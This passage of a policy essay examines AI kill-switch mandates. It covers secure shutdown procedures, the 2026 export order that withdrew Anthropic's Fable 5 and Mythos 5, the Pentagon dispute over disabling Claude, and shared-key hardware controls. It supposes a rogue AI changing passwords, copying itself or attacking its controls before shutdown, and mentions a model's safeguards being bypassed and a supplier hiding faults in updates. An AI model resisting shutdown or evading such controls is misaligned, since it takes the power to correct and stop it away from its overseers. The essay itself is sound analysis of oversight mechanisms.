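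The draft probably does not cover a developer that only publishes models for anyone to download, because it applies to companies that offer access through a hosted service or "similar mechanism". Lieu's public argument also focuses on hosted models. In a CNBC interview quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said the urgency came from "closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private. Leaving out downloadable models means many models have no mandatory off-switch, but it avoids the risk of adding a remote control to software that thousands of unrelated organisations run.

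A proposed UK amendment concerns the emergency shutdown of data centres. Cutting a data centre's power would work even if the AI had taken over the software, but it would also stop every other customer's work. The American bill is more selective, because a company could comply by withdrawing one model.

The risk added by a legal power to shut down data centres depends heavily on how the shutdown is carried out. If a minister has to telephone the operator, whose staff then cut the electricity, an attacker gains little beyond the chance to impersonate a minister. The risk is greater if the law requires each data centre to install equipment that can shut it down remotely, because an attacker who took control of that equipment could turn off a large part of the country's computing.

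A law could also make wrongful shutdowns less likely than they are now if it required companies to secure their off-switches. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone hijacks a company's existing off-switch. If a new channel for shutdown orders added 0.1 percentage points to that risk, but a security requirement halved the original 1%, the total would fall to 0.6%. The draft includes the channel but not the security requirement, so in this example the risk would rise to 1.1%.

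### How a law could protect hosted services and data centres

Congress could answer much of the objection by adding a few requirements to the bill. Most would cost little compared with the $100 million or more spent developing a covered system.

Each site that runs a covered model should have a person who can cut its power or network connection by hand. This works even if a rogue AI has changed every password, and it gives a remote hacker almost nothing to attack. But it is slow when a model runs at many sites, and each site still needs a way to verify shutdown instructions, because a caller could otherwise frighten a technician into pulling the cable.

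One engineer should be able to suspend an account, but withdrawing a model from every user should require two people with separate credentials, stored on hardware the model cannot reach. The two-person rule should also cover the appointment of new approvers, as the attack on Stryker made clear. Both people should examine the original evidence themselves.

CISA could sign each shutdown order with a key kept off its office network, and the company could confirm the order by calling a phone number agreed in advance. The order should name the system, the action and an expiry date, so that nobody could reuse an old order and a mistaken one would eventually lapse. The law could also state that a short delay to verify an order is not a violation, so that companies would not feel pressure to obey a forged order for fear of a $20 million fine.

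Because CISA itself may have been deceived, company staff also need a quick way to say that the incident described in a genuine order didn't happen. Their current formal route is an appeal that can take five days.

A shutdown law could require **drills**, in which a company practises both the shutdown and the restart on a small share of its servers. A company that has never turned off its model may find in an emergency that the control doesn't work, or that it also turns off something essential. Some drills should use a fake order to see whether the staff catch it. Drills would also provide the first real evidence about how reliable these switches are.

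The draft mentions moving work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version helps if the new one is misbehaving, but it is much less useful if someone has hijacked the developer's controls, because both versions probably depend on them. A hospital is safer with a model from a different company, or with a procedure its staff can follow without AI. Luke O'Grady made a similar point about chips in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. He wrote that the danger to human life depends on whether the systems that use the chips can switch safely to a backup.

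**Staged restrictions.** If an agent is misusing its internet access, the company can remove that access and still let the model answer questions. If one customer is causing the problem, the company can suspend that customer. These smaller steps do less damage if the alarm is false, so software could take them automatically while people decide whether to go further. But a capable AI may use the time before a full shutdown to copy itself or attack the controls. A company should therefore decide beforehand how long each step may last and what evidence would justify going straight to a full shutdown.

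## Could governments or suppliers use remote shutdown as leverage?

Yes, and they can do it without hacking anything. In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to take its two most powerful AI models offline worldwide for almost three weeks. Whoever lawfully holds a shutdown control can use it to win a trade dispute, punish a critic or enforce a contract, and sometimes the threat is enough. China's internet regulator voiced a version of this fear when it summoned Nvidia in 2025.

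### A valid order for the wrong reason

A signature check can stop a thief who has no key, but not a minister who lawfully holds the key and orders another country's chips shut down to make it drop a tax. Better cryptography doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because the targeted country is less able to ignore the order.

The defences against a lawful holder using a kill switch as leverage are mostly political and legal. A law can limit the reasons for a shutdown, a court can suspend an order, and a treaty can require other governments to agree first. Customers can also keep a second supplier.

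The risk is hard to quantify because an election or a war can change it. Some of the harm also happens without any shutdown, since a government that knows a rival can turn off its data centres may give way on an unrelated issue. The inequality set out earlier omits this harm because it includes only actual shutdowns.

It can also be hard to tell whether a lawful holder is abusing the control, because officials who use it usually say they are protecting national security, and they may believe it.

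### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore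 cut off everyone within hours.

The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited two provisions. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

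Lawyers also disagree about whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. According to the essay, Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order had a plausible legal framework. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

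The government acted because it had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that the vulnerabilities were minor and that every model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

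If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers almost nothing, and the order looks like a wrongful shutdown. But most of the published technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. The government says it made its own assessment.

**The effect on customers.** Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available, which limited the damage, but switching wasn't always simple. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that business tools that called the models automatically might be interrupted. It also told companies to check their contracts, validation procedures and industry rules before moving work to another model. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban hampered defensive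 work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter, which also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after a shutdown that had taken hours.

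The letter of 30 June cited several commitments by Anthropic as the basis for lifting the controls, Cybersecurity News reports. They included working with the government on how to release current and future models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic describes the commitments as partly a continuation of its existing work with the government, so the order may not have forced all of them.

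The clearest evidence of leverage came from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau. A June executive order had set up a voluntary process in which developers share new models with the government before release. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). The process is less voluntary if a company may lose its product by refusing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

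### Could Anthropic have switched off the Pentagon's AI?

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had accused Anthropic of being the one in control of the shutdown switch. The military had used Claude since 2024 and wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a legal label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

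Officials did argue that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during operations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces how the argument changed:

- On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".
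- On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or even shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation.
- On 24 March Michael filed another declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.
- In their later briefs, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The threat was now that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

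Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered that once a model is running on the military's systems, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The restrictions on use are only contract terms, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Each new version is a separate model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also told a federal appeals court it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" after deployment.

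On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had submitted nothing to rebut the evidence about access, and that officials had punished the company for criticising them. The court accepted that a supplier could try to hide something in an update, but said the same was true of many defence IT vendors. That seems right, and the risk is real because testing can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But a supplier trying to stop a particular military operation this way would have to plant the fault well in advance and hope that nobody found it.

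The ruling didn't end the dispute, because the Pentagon had also designated the company under a second law. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenges that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to pause the designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. At the hearing in May, the judges asked whether the "black box" nature of AI models could justify the designation, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

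Anthropic could cut off Fable's users worldwide in an evening but could not turn off the copies of Claude inside the Pentagon, because of where each model ran. A US health agency experienced a milder form of supplier control in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem after hearing about it, and nothing in the court record suggests malice.

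Federal officials themselves cut off federal users in this dispute. After Trump's order, the government's personnel office immediately blocked Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks.

### Europe's dependence on American services

European governments have two related worries. An American company might cut off a service they need, or Washington might order it to.

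The incident Europeans mention most often involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and in May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Both statements can be true. Losing one account is much less serious than a continental shutdown, but the incident showed that US sanctions could interrupt somebody's work in the Netherlands through an American supplier.

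Some European institutions have since changed what they buy. In October 2025 the court confirmed it planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company the German government owns. That month the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's software, although it had planned the change for years and also wanted to save money. The European Commission opened a tender for up to €180 million of cloud services over six years and scored bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law.

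In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. The backup is probably the more useful promise, because a lawsuit takes time and an order like the one in June takes effect at once unless a judge suspends it. Anthropic publicly disagreed with that order but obeyed it the same evening.

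These purchases are small compared with the whole market. Synergy Research Group estimated that European companies had about 15% of Europe's cloud market in 2025, roughly the same as in 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70%. Most of the well-publicised changes involve email, documents and storage, so a ministry that moves its email to a German supplier may still rely on an American AI model.

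The June order gave European governments a much more direct example than Khan's email account, because it made no exception for allies.

A kill switch in AI chips would make this dependence harder to escape. Today a European government can move its work to a European cloud company whose machines Washington cannot control remotely. If the Nvidia chips in those machines needed a licence from an American agency to keep running, changing cloud companies would not help, and the government would have to find different chips.

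### Would a mandate add to powers that already exist?

A mandate would add less leverage over hosted models than one might expect, because Washington got Fable withdrawn without a kill switch law. Kessler told the House hearing that the Commerce Department could send such a letter without the formal sign-off that export licences usually need from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The AI Kill Switch Act sets stricter conditions, since it lists the incidents it covers and requires consultation with other agencies.

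The Act would not replace the export power. Amazon's finding doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident in the draft, because a user had talked the model past its safeguards and the model hadn't resisted human control. Commerce could send another export letter the day after the Act passed. For the Act's limits to mean much, Congress would have to make the Act the only lawful route to an emergency shutdown or put similar limits on export letters.

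Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a law that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Such a law could reduce the risk of abuse even though it would formally give the government a new power.

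A kill switch mandate would still increase the government's power in some ways. A shutdown order would be harder to challenge in court, and it would reach American users directly. In June, Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. Their complaints made the order politically difficult for the government. If AI companies now build reliable nationality checks, the next order could cut off only foreigners, and officials might find it easier to issue.

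When a customer runs a model on its own machines, the developer may be unable to shut it down remotely. Anthropic, for example, couldn't access the Pentagon's copies. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy would create the access that the Pentagon said it feared.

**A mandate would add the most leverage when applied to chips.** Under export law, the United States can stop future sales, but it can't turn off a chip that is already running in Frankfurt or Riyadh. If chips needed operating licences, it could withdraw permission at any time while a chip was in use, even over a disagreement that arose years after the sale.

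### Sharing the switch among states

Some proposals would divide authority over remote shutdown among several jurisdictions so that no single country controls it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari found no detailed design for such an arrangement. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political and doubts that better engineering alone can resolve it.

A switch that can shut down AI systems without a government's consent gives whoever controls it leverage over that government. Each remedy weakens that leverage by making a shutdown slower or less certain.

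**Several states hold keys.** Quorum control works better against thieves than against governments, because a thief has to break into several places, while governments form alliances. Suppose the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, China and India each hold a key, and any three can order a shutdown. The first three already coordinate their export controls on chipmaking equipment. Together they could lawfully turn off chips in China or India, as the quorum rules allow. The choice of key-holders therefore matters more than their number, and Ansari lists it among the open questions.

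Sharing the keys also delays a shutdown, and a rogue AI could do a lot within hours. If the five governments would take 1, 2, 6, 24 and 72 hours to approve an order, approval takes 6 hours under a rule requiring any three and 72 hours under a rule requiring all five.

If each state can veto shutdowns on its own territory, other states would find it hard to use them as leverage against it. But the country with the dangerous AI may veto a necessary shutdown, perhaps because it doesn't believe the warning or because its own military runs the system.

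A treaty could limit this leverage by letting a majority of member states order a short shutdown, such as 48 hours, and requiring the host country's consent to extend it. The treaty would also have to require new evidence for a second order, because otherwise the majority could repeat the first one every two days. Even a 48-hour shutdown might be intolerable during a war.

Vetoes need particular care when licences expire, because a rule that every government must sign each renewal would let any one of them shut the system down by refusing to sign. To protect users, governments must instead be able to veto a decision to stop renewing.

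FlexHEG's designers recommend building its guarantee processor from open-source parts so that outsiders can check how it works. An importing country could then see who can send commands and what the commands do, but this wouldn't delay a shutdown or restrain anyone who lawfully controls the switch. Publishing the design may make the switch more reliable if outsiders find mistakes early, although owners who want to defeat it can study the design too.

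An importing country may want inspectors to check whether its chips contain a hidden switch that the published design leaves out. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it would be in every chip of a production run. That should make inspection easier, since any sample should contain the backdoor, but inspectors would still have to find a small malicious circuit among tens of billions of transistors. Finding nothing would not fully prove that the chips are safe from remote shutdown.

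International inspectors would have the opposite concern, that the host country had disabled the agreed switch in some of its chips. Sampling works better here. If 1% of the chips have been altered and inspectors can recognise the damage, a random sample of 300 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Ansari recommends aiming for this kind of evidence of tampering rather than a tamper-proof chip, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. Inspections add no delay to an emergency order, but they are labour-intensive, and a country could alter its chips between visits, so the switch might fail when needed.

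If only the host country can trigger a shutdown, foreign governments could ask for one but could not carry it out. This removes almost all of the leverage. Shutdown can still be fast, because the operator only has to cut the power. This arrangement is also closer to the nuclear precedent than a shared remote switch would be, because the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot turn off their reactors remotely.

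Other countries could check whether the host had complied. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared imaging can detect, so a host would struggle to fake a shutdown. This check would work best for a complete shutdown, since power use alone doesn't reveal which jobs are running. If the host refuses to shut a data centre down, the other countries are left with diplomacy, sanctions or force. Local control also doesn't prevent the use of smuggled chips in a country that never joined the agreement.

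For countries that trust each other reasonably well, local control with inspections looks like the best of these options. Most emergencies would probably threaten the host country too, so it would have its own reasons to act. A remote switch is more useful against a government that would refuse to act, but that government is the least likely to buy chips that contain one.

An importing country may have other chips to buy before long. Remote control over hardware depends on a very small number of companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, making the most advanced chips. Ansari cites a game-theory study in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's efforts to make its own. A chip that Washington could turn off at will would give every importing country a similar incentive, and each one that moved to another supplier would reduce the number of chips Washington could shut down.
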